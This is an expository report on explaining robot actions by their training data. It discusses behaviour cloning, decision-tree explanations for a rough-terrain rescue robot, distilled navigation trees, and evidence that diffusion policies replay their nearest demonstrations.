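# Explaining Robot Decisions by Their Training Data

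## What it means to explain a robot's action by its training data

A training-data explanation accounts for a robot's action by pointing to the data from which the robot learned its behaviour. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people. Most work in that field explains a decision by the system's current input, such as which parts of an image or which entries on a form led to it. That would nearly be enough for a robot that follows rules its engineers wrote, since people could ask the engineers where a rule came from. But when a robot learns its behaviour, a training procedure fits the rule to recorded examples, so if the rule is bad, the reason may well lie in those examples.

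Suppose a user types an instruction for a robot arm to take a blue atlas from a bookshelf, but the arm pulls out the grey dictionary beside it. This example is imaginary, but *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure in a real arm, which often pulled out the right book with the wrong motion because the background was white.

### How the arm learned to pull books

The arm's *policy* is the rule that turns what the arm senses into what it does next. An observation consists of camera images and readings of the arm's joint positions. An action is a command, such as a new position for each joint. The policy, which roboticists write as π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a given the observation o, and the arm applies it repeatedly during a single reach. A *rollout* is one run of a trained policy, from the start of a task to success or failure. The reach that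 ended with the dictionary in the gripper was a failed rollout.

For most of the history of robotics, engineers derived the rules that control a robot from equations of motion. Many have since turned to methods that learn these rules from data. *Robot Learning*, a tutorial on the newer methods by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), explains why: friction, contact and soft materials are hard to model, and a modest error in the model can greatly change the robot's movement.

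In *behaviour cloning*, a person steers the robot arm through a task, often by moving a second arm whose positions the first arm copies, while software records the observations and the commands. Each recording is a *demonstration*, a sequence of observation-action pairs (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on. Training then searches for the function f that minimises the average of L(a, f(o)) over all recorded pairs, where L measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one. Mathematically, this is ordinary regression. IEEE's *Robot Learning*, an online reference page, describes behaviour cloning as the simplest form of imitation learning.

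The training objective does not refer to atlases. If the atlas stood at the left end of the shelf in every demonstration, "reach for the atlas" and "reach for the left end" predict the recorded actions equally well, so the objective does not favor the rule the operators intended. A policy that learns to reach for the left end has learned a *shortcut*, because it relies on a feature that accompanied the correct action in the data but does not determine it. If someone puts the dictionary at the left end, the arm takes the dictionary instead of the atlas.

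Capuano and colleagues describe other ways for cloning to go wrong. If the arm strays slightly from the recorded paths, its camera images differ slightly from those in the data, so the policy predicts a little worse and the arm strays further. The policy has itself caused a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. Also, if some operators reached for an object from the left and others from the right, a policy that outputs one best guess tends to average the two, which may produce a movement that no operator made. Newer policies largely avoid this averaging by learning the whole spread of recorded actions and drawing from it. Even without these problems, a cloned policy can at best match the people who demonstrated the task.

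*Reinforcement learning* can train a robot without an operator. After each action the arm tries, it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, such as a point when the atlas comes out or a penalty when a book falls. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Untrained policies move the robot erratically and can damage the hardware, so much of the training takes place in simulation. The training data are mostly the robot's own attempts, including failures, though engineers sometimes add demonstrations. Explaining an action by its data therefore mostly means tracing it to the robot's earlier attempts.

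The arm in the example takes written instructions, so its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one on top of a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train the combination on demonstrations. The policy may therefore have learned what an atlas looks like from captioned pictures on the web, and how to grip a spine from an operator in a laboratory. Either source could be the reason the arm pulls out the wrong book.

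*Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as the most widely used approach in robot learning and vision-language-action models as a central paradigm. The two overlap because, as Capuano and colleagues observe, the large models still learn mainly by reproducing demonstrations. However, they need far more demonstrations. RT-1, an early large model, learned from about 130,000 that people recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. π0, a vision-language-action model from 2024, learned from more than ten million, and only about 9.1 per cent of its training data is openly available. An outsider who wanted to explain one of π0's actions by its training data would depend on the developer for nearly all of that data.

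### Source, depth and scope

People accept different kinds of answers to "why". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) sorts explanations along three dimensions so that people can specify the kind they need. The paper dates from 2018 but was not posted to a preprint server until February 2026, so its remarks on the state of the field describe 2018.

*Source* concerns where the explanatory information came from. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps the meaning that process had. A *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from a separate module, or from an observer who knows only the inputs and outputs. If a language model received the video of the failed reach and returned "the atlas was in shadow", that would be a rationalisation, though it might still be right. Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many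 explanations fit any one decision, as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one matches the process that produced it. The person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is introspective or a rationalisation. Sheh and Monteath allow for a continuum between the two. They also set aside the degenerate case of printing out every weight and activation of a neural network, which is introspective in a sense but useless.

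Explanations of a robot's decision differ in *depth*, and only the deepest kind covers training data. An *attribute explanation* describes the role that features of the present situation played in the decision. It may only identify those features, as a *saliency map* does by highlighting the pixels that most influenced the decision, or it may also show how the system used them, as the branches of a decision tree do. A *model explanation* adds how the model arose from training data and background knowledge. Training-data explanations are the part of a model explanation that concerns the data. Sheh and Monteath found model explanations "largely forgotten" in the literature at the time.

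Explanations also differ in *scope*. A *justification* explains a particular decision or group of decisions, such as why the arm took the dictionary. *Teaching* conveys how the system behaves more generally, for example by showing a user how far the atlas would have to move before the policy made the arm choose it.

Sheh and Monteath argue that depth matters using the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map might highlight the shell. The people in charge would then know which part of the image mattered, but not how the system would handle the next image, because quite different training histories can produce the same map. If the training set held many photographs of weapons in mottled camouflage, the system may misjudge anything mottled. If someone mislabelled a batch of turtle photographs, the problem may be limited to turtles, and correct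 labels would fix it. Sheh and Monteath therefore also want the model explanation, which they write may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

The example has two small weaknesses. First, one could find the other errors without any training data, by showing the system mottled rugs and more turtles. The data still help a great deal in choosing which images to test, because the possibilities are endless. Second, Sheh and Monteath take the turtle from a 2017 paper by Athalye and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a classifier. Such an attack exploits the trained network as it stands, and the error may not be due to any particular set of training images.

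An explanation can cite the training data without being introspective. Sheh and Monteath imagine a service robot that has taken a long route around a building and, when a user asks why, answers, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." This explanation has model depth, since it cites something the robot learned from. But they class it as a post-hoc rationalisation, which makes sense of the decision using everything the robot has on record. Fred's instruction may have played no part in the choice of route. They think such an explanation will often be enough for everyday users, and that one people can accept may even serve better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour where people are likely to observe it.

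For accident investigation and legal compliance, by contrast, they hold that the explanation must be introspective and reach model depth, whether it concerns one decision or the system's overall behaviour. (The passage swaps the words "Scope" and "Depth"; this reading follows the paper's own definitions.) Where a technique cannot readily supply such explanations, they advise "extreme caution" in using it for these purposes.

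Sheh and Monteath argue for this demanding standard but don't test it. Most of the policies described above are neural networks, and they concede that even an explanation drawn from inside a network may not reflect the operation that produced the decision. A model that can be traced from end to end doesn't always help either. A decision tree that splits on x and y separately needs many if-then rules to learn a boundary as simple as the diagonal y = x, and those rules are about as informative to a reader as a network's weights.

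### Four kinds of training-data explanation

"Model explanation" is a broad category, and two explanations within it can share little beyond a mention of data. This report introduces a division into four kinds to make them easier to compare. The division is not standard. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022), for example, classifies explainable robots by whether they plan or react, by application, by transparency and by whether a method works outside a single domain, and has no heading for training data.

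An *origin explanation* describes where the relevant data came from and how they were made, including who recorded the demonstrations at this shelf, on what robot, and with what instructions. Perhaps one operator recorded them all in an afternoon and never thought to move the atlas. The robot that cites Fred gives this kind of explanation. It depends on records from the time of collection. The dataset format that Capuano and colleagues describe has room for a description of the task, the type of robot and the recording rate, but the operator's identity and instructions are not among the items they list. An origin explanation can also be true but irrelevant, if that afternoon's recordings did not influence this reach.

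A *similarity explanation* shows the training examples that most resemble the moment when the arm went wrong, such as five frames of the same shelf in which the gripper is always heading left. People understand such an answer immediately, but the choice of examples depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Two frames that look alike to a person, or to a separate image-comparison program, may be far apart in the policy's internal representation. Sheh and Monteath classify a request for similar instances as teaching, presumably because the answer conveys how the system groups cases and need not explain why it made this particular choice.

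An *influence explanation* is counterfactual. Would the arm have taken the atlas if certain demonstrations had been absent, or had counted for less? Write θ(D) for the policy's parameters after training on the dataset D, and b for some measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the arm reaches for the atlas. The influence of leaving out demonstration z is then

b(θ(D without z)) − b(θ(D)).

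A positive value means that the arm would have been more likely to take the atlas without z. Computing this value directly would require retraining the policy for every demonstration, which is infeasible for a large model. Methods of *data attribution*, which score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour, can approximate the difference, and Agia and colleagues define the aim of such methods in terms of it. A demonstration that closely resembles the present scene can still score near zero. If there are fifty nearly identical demonstrations, for example, removing any one changes almost nothing because the other forty-nine remain.

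Sometimes no single demonstration is at fault. A *dataset explanation* attributes the robot's action to a property of the whole collection, such as a gap or a misleading correlation. For the book, it describes what the policy learned, or failed to learn, from the demonstrations as a whole. Perhaps no recording shows a grey book next to a blue one, or the atlas stood at the left end in all of them. This is the natural explanation for the shortcut described earlier, because every demonstration was correct in itself. But any large dataset has many gaps and correlations, so someone still has to show that the one cited affected the action, for example by moving the atlas and watching what the arm does.

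None of the four is introspective, which is a problem if one takes the forensic standard literally. But an influence explanation can be tested by retraining, a merit the standard leaves out. An investigator with the data and enough computing power can remove the suspect demonstrations, retrain the network several times (because training is partly random) and see whether the arm now takes the atlas. If it does, the investigator has evidence about causes that doesn't depend on inspecting the network's internals.

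### Questions that need no training data

Many of the questions people have about a robot can be answered without reference to its training data. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. The largest group, 21.4 per cent, was about details of execution, such as what the robot did, which objects it used and where it put them. Another 8.1 per cent were about the state of the surroundings. People can answer most questions of these two kinds by checking a log of the run or the camera image.

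If the robot has a separate detector and stores its output, that record shows which object the camera detected. A policy that maps images directly to movements may contain no such record. An investigator would then have to examine the image itself or a saliency map, neither of which requires training data. The training data become relevant at the next step, when someone asks why the detector or the policy mistook a grey dictionary for a blue atlas.

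Of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, 6.4 per cent were about how the robot knew something. They count perception, learning and prior information among the possible sources of such knowledge, so only some of these questions concern training data. Why-questions made up 9.8 per cent, and many of them can be answered by describing the situation. These shares are a poor guide to what people would ask after an accident, because the videos came from public robot demonstrations and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure. Participants rated questions about potential problems as the most important, such as what happens if the robot drops something or how it makes sure that it does the task correctly, though these made up only 6.1 per cent. Such questions are close to the worry about the turtle, and training data may help answer them.

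Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model without access to the relevant records may confabulate. A chat interface with access to the arm's execution log can report when the gripper closed on the dictionary. If a user asks which demonstrations taught the arm to go left, any answer the interface gives without access to the training set is a guess.

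## A rough-terrain robot that answers from its decision tree

A *decision tree* is one kind of policy that lets an engineer look up the training examples that belong to an action. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an observation, such as whether the step ahead is higher than 12 centimetres, and each route through the tests ends at a *leaf*, which holds the action to take. Sheh (2017), in *Why did you do that?*, argued that decision trees are particularly well suited to robots that have to explain their decisions. He illustrated this with a robot that learned to drive over rough terrain, both in simulation and in reality.

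### Learning to drive over rubble

Sheh had worked on the problem for years at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. According to *Rescue Robots*, UNSW's page about its project, a robot is meant to enter a disaster site, such as one left by an earthquake, search for survivors and map the site for the human rescuers who follow. The project's publications include two papers, from 2006 and 2011, on behaviour cloning for driving over rough ground.

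Behaviour cloning in this tradition predates large neural policies. An induction program produced the policy, which could be a set of rules that a person can read. But Bain and Sammut (2001) report in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that the early clones were brittle and hard to understand.

The readability of the rules depends a good deal on the features they refer to. A rough-terrain robot may carry a range camera, which records the distance to each point in view, and a tree that tested raw distances would produce answers like "because point 4,112 was nearer than 80 centimetres". In *Extracting Terrain Features from Range Images for Autonomous Random Stepfield Traversal*, Sheh, Kadous and colleagues (2007) describe software that built a model of the terrain from the range data and was taught by a human expert which patterns in the model were significant. They tried the early stages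 on a real robot crossing stepfields, which are standardised test terrains made of posts of different heights.

A program can grow the tree from such features and the operator's commands. Bewley and Lawry (2021) describe in *TRIPLETREE* how CART, a widely used procedure from 1984, does this. CART starts with all the training examples in one group and looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the different actions. It measures how mixed a group is by its *Gini impurity*, 1 − Σ pₐ², where pₐ is the share of the group's examples with action a. A group in which every example has the same action scores 0. CART picks the split that reduces the impurity most, weighting each new group by its size. It then splits the new groups in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth. It labels each leaf with the most common action among its examples.

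Unlike a neural network, a decision tree puts each training example in exactly one leaf, so we can tell which examples belong to a given action.

### Forty examples in one leaf

Suppose the robot turns left in front of a step and a bystander asks why. The path through the tree consists of three tests (the numbers are invented): the step is higher than 12 centimetres, the robot is leaning by less than 10 degrees, and the step is at least 5 centimetres lower on the left than on the right. Reading out the path gives an attribute explanation: "I turned left because the step was high, I was nearly level and the left side was lower."

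The tree also shows how much each test mattered. If 100 training examples passed the first two tests, and the operator turned left in 40 of them and drove forward in 60, the impurity of this group is 0.48. The third test, which compares left and right, sends 40 examples to the robot's leaf, of which 34 are left turns (impurity 0.255), and 60 to another leaf, of which 6 are left turns (impurity 0.18). The weighted average is now 0.21, so the third test removed more than half of the remaining impurity. Sheh and Monteath point out that such information can show which rules were most important, which ones the present case supports best, and which rules on other branches would have mattered if the case had been slightly different.

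None of this yet refers to where the examples came from. Sheh's further proposal was to draw explanations from knowledge of how the training data was generated, beyond what the structure of the tree provides. For that, someone has to keep a note with each example, such as whether it came from the simulator or the real robot. Sheh and Monteath think developers can retain such metadata from the training process or sometimes infer it afterwards. For the leaf in question, the notes might give these counts:

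| Source of example | Turned left | Drove forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| Real robot | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 34 | 6 | 40 |

The robot can now give a support explanation, "In 34 of the 40 training examples like this one, the operator turned left," and an origin explanation, "36 of the 40 came from a simulator." An engineer would want to know both, because in the four examples from the real robot, the operator mostly drove forward. Perhaps the simulated tracks slip on high steps where the real ones grip. Four examples are too few to establish that, but they are a good reason to test the real robot on a high step.

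The counts are easy to overinterpret. If nine tenths of the whole dataset came from simulation, 36 out of 40 is the expected share. If only half of it did, the real robot seldom reached this kind of place, perhaps because the operators steered around it. The examples may also not be independent. A recorder that stores ten examples a second collects 40 in four seconds, so all the support for a rule could come from one operator's handling of one step. A more useful answer would count runs as well as examples.

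The leaf also provides a similarity explanation without requiring a separate measure of similarity. The policy treats the 40 examples identically, so they are alike in the only sense relevant to it. But the boundaries are abrupt. The tree puts a step of 11.9 centimetres and one of 12.1 centimetres on different branches, even if they are otherwise the same, so the most instructive example may lie just outside the leaf.

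If the tree's tests stayed the same, removing the simulated examples would leave the leaf with one left turn and three forward drives, and its action would change to driving forward. But the tests would probably change too. CART chose the 12-centimetre threshold using examples that are now in many different leaves, and without the simulated ones it might have chosen another threshold or another feature. The examples in a leaf are therefore only some of those that influenced its action. To find out what the robot would have done without the simulated data, an engineer has to delete that data and grow the tree again, which is quick for a small tree.

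### When the rules multiply

The example suited the decision tree because one of its features was the difference in height between the left and right sides of the step. Suppose the program had only the two heights, x on the left and y on the right, and the operator always turned towards the lower side. The true boundary would then be the diagonal y = x from Sheh and Monteath's example. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it would have to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

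For heights from 0 to 20 centimetres, a staircase that stays within one centimetre of the diagonal can use ten strips, each 2 centimetres wide, with one threshold for y in each strip, giving twenty leaves. One leaf might give the answer "because the left side was between 6 and 8 centimetres high and the right side was above 7". This accurately describes the tree's calculation, but a listener would struggle to work out that the robot chooses the lower side. Sheh and Monteath conclude that, for these features, such a tree does not support introspective or teaching explanations at all, even though anyone can trace the path.

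Splitting the examples among many leaves also makes the answers about data less informative. If 100 examples are spread over twenty leaves, each leaf has five on average, and knowing that four of the five came from a simulator is weak evidence for any conclusion. An engineer who looked at one leaf at a time could miss a disagreement between simulation and reality that is obvious when the examples are pooled.

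One remedy is to supply the difference x − y as a feature, which reduces the staircase to a single test, but someone has to know in advance that the difference matters. Another is to use a *multivariate* tree, which can test a combination of features at once. *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* tried representing cloned control skills as single-feature trees, multivariate trees and logical rules. It reports more robust and less complex controllers than those in its comparison, but it also changed how it modelled the operator's skill, so the form of the tree may not explain all of the improvement.

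### A tree copied from a network

Many robots now learn from observations too complicated for a decision tree to learn from well directly. Engineers can still get a tree by *distillation*, which means training one policy, here the tree, to imitate another. Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) did this in *XAI-N* for a robot that has to reach a goal or follow a person without hitting moving obstacles.

Roth and colleagues first trained a neural network by reinforcement learning in simulation. Then they ran the network for many episodes and recorded each state together with the action the network chose. Using VIPER, an existing distillation method, they sampled several datasets from these recordings, grew a tree from each with CART, and kept the tree that earned the highest average reward in trials. Each state consisted of 213 numbers, and the tree chose among six actions. They derived the tree from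 a network because growing one directly in a complex environment is often too slow or too difficult.

The finished tree replaces the network and drives the robot itself. The path through the tree is therefore the real decision process, and an attribute explanation read from it is introspective. The training examples in XAI-N's leaves come from the network, whereas those in Sheh's setting come from a human driver. If a leaf holds 40 examples and 34 of them are left turns, an engineer learns only that the network usually turned left in such states. Why it did so depends on the network's own trial runs and the rewards it received, which are not in the tree's dataset.

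Bewley and Lawry grow a tree from an agent's recorded behaviour without assuming anything about the agent's origin. Their procedure is the same whether the agent was produced by reinforcement learning, by evolution or by an engineer writing rules by hand. Nobody can therefore learn from the tree's examples alone how the agent came to behave as it does.

Such a tree can still become more informative about behaviour. Bewley and Lawry's version groups states by the agent's action, the reward it goes on to collect and how the state changes, and records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another. They tested it on a simulated vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end, using 10,000 recorded steps for each of four policies. Trees that weighted the three criteria equally needed more leaves, but eventually predicted the vehicle's actions almost as well as trees grown for actions alone.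 A user could therefore use such a tree to find out what usually happens next as well as what the vehicle will do.

### Repairs without retraining

Roth and colleagues wanted a tree mainly because they could edit it. One fault they addressed was *freezing*, in which the robot stops in front of an obstacle and stays there until the obstacle moves. Their program finds every leaf whose action is "stop" and whose states show little or no movement among the obstacles. It replaces "stop" with a turn on the spot, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right and otherwise to the right. Because the robot turns without moving forward, it can look for a way out with little risk of hitting something.

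Roth and colleagues also addressed oscillation, in which the robot swings back and forth as it rounds an obstacle. They ran the tree in simulation, found the parts that contributed to the swinging, and changed or added nodes with gentler movements, which raised the number of actions from six to ten. Another edit kept the robot from getting in the way of a person it was following. They report that the edited policies froze and oscillated less, and that in some cases edits can make the tree outperform the network on navigation measures. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, among pedestrians.

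These gains are good evidence that a tree is easier to repair than a network, but weaker evidence that it is easier to understand, since a program found the freezing leaves and nobody had to make sense of a tree over 213 features. In discussing how "repairable" a system is, Sheh and Monteath note that retraining on the misclassified examples may be enough in some applications, while others may need proof that all similar errors are gone and that the system has not forgotten what it did correctly. The search helps with the first of these proofs because it scans every leaf and so covers all the cases that match its definition of freezing, though it doesn't show that the new action is right in each of them.

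Editing also breaks the link between an action and its examples. Suppose all 40 examples in a leaf are labeled "stop", but the repair changed the leaf's action to "turn left". If the robot turns left, anyone who looks up the leaf's training data will find only examples of stopping. The correct origin explanation is that an engineer's program changed the leaf, and the robot can give it only if someone recorded the edit.

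### What listeners make of the answers

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who hears it. Sheh and Monteath suggest that accident investigators, who are the strictest about where an explanation comes from, may be the easiest audience to explain things to, because they are already heavily invested in understanding the system. A bystander who has just watched a robot turn left is less likely to work through a table of counts.

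In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), Anik and Bunt studied how ordinary users react to information about a system's training data. They first asked people what they would find most useful to know, then showed participants descriptions of the data in four scenarios. The results suggest that such descriptions can affect how much people trust a system and help them judge whether it is fair. The study was about machine-learning systems in general, but someone standing next to a robot can also see what it did, and may give that more weight than any account of its data.

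*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how people work with agents that explain their decisions, found benefits in counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. A decision tree can supply both. An answer such as "34 of 40 examples" is close to a confidence score and may help a bystander about as little. A bystander can check the counterfactual "If the left side had been as high as the right, I would have driven forward" by moving a block of wood. A counterfactual about the data, such as "Without the simulated examples, I would have driven forward", is harder to judge because the bystander would have to retrain the robot to test it.

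## A manipulation policy that seems to recall its training actions

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves where an engineer can look up the training examples behind an action. Training spreads what the network learns from each demonstration over millions of weights and mixes it with what it learns from the others. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion policies, a popular kind of neural policy, nevertheless work like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the current camera view and repeating the movements recorded with it. If they are right, showing a user the nearest demonstration would come close to giving the real reason for a movement.

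### From noise to movement

A *diffusion policy* produces movements the way many image generators produce pictures, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for robots and reported an average improvement of 46.9 per cent over earlier methods on 15 tasks.

Training uses ordinary demonstrations. The program takes a short recorded sequence of actions, A⁰, and adds random noise ε to it, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen level k. The network receives the noisy sequence, the level and the camera images o from that moment, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the squared error

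‖ε − ε_θ(o, A⁰ + ε, k)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

When the robot runs, an image encoder first condenses the latest camera images into a list of numbers. The policy then draws a sequence Aᴷ of pure noise, which would make the arm jitter if it were carried out, and refines it K times:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − η ε_θ(o, Aᵏ, k) + z).

Each step subtracts some of the predicted noise. The constants α and η control the size of the step, and z is a little fresh noise. The final result, A⁰, is a usable sequence of positions. The robot carries out the first part, takes new images and starts again from new noise. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used 10 steps on the real robot. Those 10 steps took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

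The initial noise can affect what the robot does. In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, an arm pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. Their policy sometimes went left and sometimes right from the same position, so the random draw of noise might be the best explanation for why it went left. This may be rare, though. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, repeated the draw many times on the same task and found that every sequence went to one side. They also had the arm carry out the average of 64 draws, which should fail badly if the draws were split between left and right, but the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

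### Why a network might copy

A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations, and engineers keep training it long after its error on held-out data has begun to rise. This overfitting would normally make a model worse. To see whether stopping earlier would help, He and colleagues held out a third of their data. The held-out error was lowest at around step 650, but the policy could not yet reproduce even its training actions at that point, and it became useful only by overfitting.

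There is also a mathematical reason to expect copying. If we ignore the images and the training set consists of the sequences A₁ to Aₙ, the training problem has an exact solution. For a noisy sequence A, the best estimate of the clean sequence is the weighted average Σ wᵢAᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖A − Aᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where σ is the current noise level. As σ shrinks, the nearest training sequence gets almost all the weight, and the process ends on a copy of it. He and colleagues cite earlier work on image generators for this point. A network can produce something new only because it solves the training problem imperfectly.

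For a new image, however, the training data contain no correct answer, so the output depends on how the network generalizes from its training. The network might blend the movements of several similar demonstrations or reproduce the movement from just one.

A toy example suggests that copying depends on the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained a diffusion network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. When they gave it 20 training points, its outputs landed on those 20 points. With 100,000, it reproduced the whole outline. Even with little data, the network did not always copy. On an ellipse, it filled in the curve between training points that were close together, but not across larger gaps.

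### Thirty cups, a cat and a dog

For the main test, He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup. Each had the cup in a different place, evenly spaced over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. One camera was fixed and another sat on the arm's wrist. After training a diffusion policy with Chi and colleagues' code, they compared the sequences it produced with all 30 recordings, using the score

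S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2).

Here d(r, 1) is the average distance between the policy's path and the closest recorded path, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that recording and the second-closest. An exact copy of the closest recording scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5.

The scores were close to 1 when the cup was in a training position. Any well-fitted policy should score that high there, so the new positions are more informative. When the cup stood between training positions, the path closely matched one of the four neighbouring recordings, whereas a policy that generalised would have blended them. The same happened when He and colleagues moved the cup slowly through the empty square, and when they moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They do not claim that these movements were good, and an arm that repeats the reach for a neighbouring position may well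 miss the cup.

They then left the cup in a training position and disturbed the scene. They added unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still output a sequence very close to a recorded one, even when shown the cat. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to output sequences close to the same one or two recordings. In five of the seven disturbed scenes, it picked the recording that matched the cup's position. The wrist camera presumably still showed the real scene, which may account for some of the correct choices.

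The cat and the dog are the most striking part of the study, but I would not rest the hypothesis on them.

Pan and colleagues offer a different account of why diffusion policies do well. They find that, given an unfamiliar observation, these policies still output a plausible action, though not necessarily one from the training set. They call this property *manifold adherence*. Such a policy would also output a sensible-looking reach when shown a picture of a cat, and the nearest training recording would resemble that reach without being its source. The cups placed between training positions are better than the cat picture for distinguishing this account from recall, because a merely plausible path could run anywhere among the neighbouring training paths, and the observed paths each followed one of them.

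In a revised version, He and colleagues added two simulated tasks, moving a can and fitting a square ring onto a peg, each with 196 training runs. The average scores were 0.88 and 0.82, with average deviations of 2.0 and 4.4 millimetres from the nearest recording. A policy that blended two neighbouring recordings perfectly would score between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75 if the test cases were spread evenly between the two recordings. The simulated results are closer to copying than to blending, but not by a wide margin.

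All these scores compare movements with movements, so the idea that the policy finds a recording by matching images in its internal representation is an inference from them.

### A lookup table built on purpose

If a diffusion policy is effectively a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do about as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder passes both camera images through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, combines the result with the gripper's position and orientation, and outputs an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the scene. To train the encoder, they make two altered versions of each recorded frame and use contrastive learning, which adjusts the encoder to give these two similar embeddings and different frames dissimilar ones.

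ALT then stores the embedding of every frame in every demonstration, along with the demonstration's number and the frame's place in it. At run time it encodes the current scene, finds the most similar stored embedding and replays the recorded actions from that frame onwards. If the best match's similarity is below a set threshold, ALT raises a warning and the robot switches to a safe fallback.

He and colleagues compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a search for the nearest recording by raw pixels:

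| Method | Success on the robot, cup in training positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT (threshold 0.75, without gripper pose) | 100% | 0.009 s |

ALT also took up 45.5 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. The gain in speed depends on the set-up, since Chi and colleagues reported 0.1 seconds, far less than 2.65 seconds. More importantly, the success rates come from cup positions in the training data, where replaying a recording should work. They show that a lookup table is enough for this task, but not that the diffusion policy is itself a lookup table.

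The warning is hard to calibrate. At a threshold of 0.9, the version without gripper pose raised the warning in all seven disturbed scenes. At 0.75, it raised the warning in only two and chose the correct recording in the other five. If both settings used the same encoder, at least five of the seven warnings at 0.9 stopped a robot that had already found the right movement. He and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needed careful tuning. Someone who receives the warning learns that no demonstration closely resembles the present scene, which is a simple dataset explanation, but does not learn whether the robot was about to fail.

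When ALT does act, its explanation is exact. "I am replaying demonstration 17 from frame 42" describes the computation that moved the arm, so it is introspective in Sheh and Monteath's sense and also cites training data. It does not show why the encoder placed the current scene close to that frame, which might have been because of the cup or a shadow. Using ALT to explain a diffusion policy on another robot would be a rationalisation, because ALT's encoder learned its own measure of similarity, not the diffusion policy's.

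### When two demonstrations are nearly the same

Even for a policy that really does copy the nearest demonstration, the nearest demonstration may not be one that the robot needed. Suppose an operator recorded demonstration A with the cup 1 millimetre from where it now stands, and B with the cup 2 millimetres away. The next closest, C, is 60 millimetres off, and the gripper can tolerate an error of 20. These numbers are invented, but they show what deleting data would do:

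| Deleted | Demonstration copied | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 1 mm | Grasp |
| A | B | 2 mm | Grasp |
| B | A | 1 mm | Grasp |
| A and B | C | 60 mm | Miss |

The similarity explanation is demonstration A, which is correct because the arm copied A. But A has zero influence on success, because the arm would still have succeeded using B, and B has zero influence for the same reason. An engineer who deleted demonstrations one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the arm misses the cup when both are deleted. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining, can mislead in the same way if someone adds up the scores of individual demonstrations.

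Each answer suits a different purpose. An engineer who wants to know where a strange flick of the wrist came from should look at A, but getting rid of the flick means removing or correcting B as well, if B contains it. If different operators recorded A and B, blaming A's operator for a bad grasp would be based on a difference of one millimetre.

The experiments by He and colleagues do not cover this case. They recorded only one demonstration per cup position, so that different ways of grasping the same cup would not confuse the results, and they did not delete demonstrations to see what the policy would copy instead. Their score would also be misleading here. If the paths of A and B are 1 millimetre apart and the arm strays 1 millimetre from A, then S = 1 − 1/1 = 0, although the arm has plainly followed the recordings.

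A demonstration can also influence the robot's action without resembling the current scene. A diffusion policy learns its image encoder from all the demonstrations at once, so a recording from the far side of the table can affect which images count as close. Deleting that recording might therefore change which demonstration the arm copies. With ALT, an engineer can separate the recording's effect as a stored entry from its effect on the encoder by first deleting the entry and repeating the search, which is quick, and then retraining the encoder without the recording.

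### Other policies and larger datasets

A small dataset does not by itself lead to copying. The 2026 ICLR version of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy copied recorded movements. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), another method that outputs short sequences of actions, blended recorded movements and performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive prior training, also blended them but performed well, though conference slides by He and colleagues describe its behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mix of blending and memorisation. For ACT, a single nearest demonstration would therefore be a misleading explanation, because the movement came from several.

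He and colleagues leave open whether diffusion policies still copy when they learn from much larger datasets. They suggest that with enough data the policies may begin to generalise, as the network did with the star. They expect that ALT will probably not scale well.

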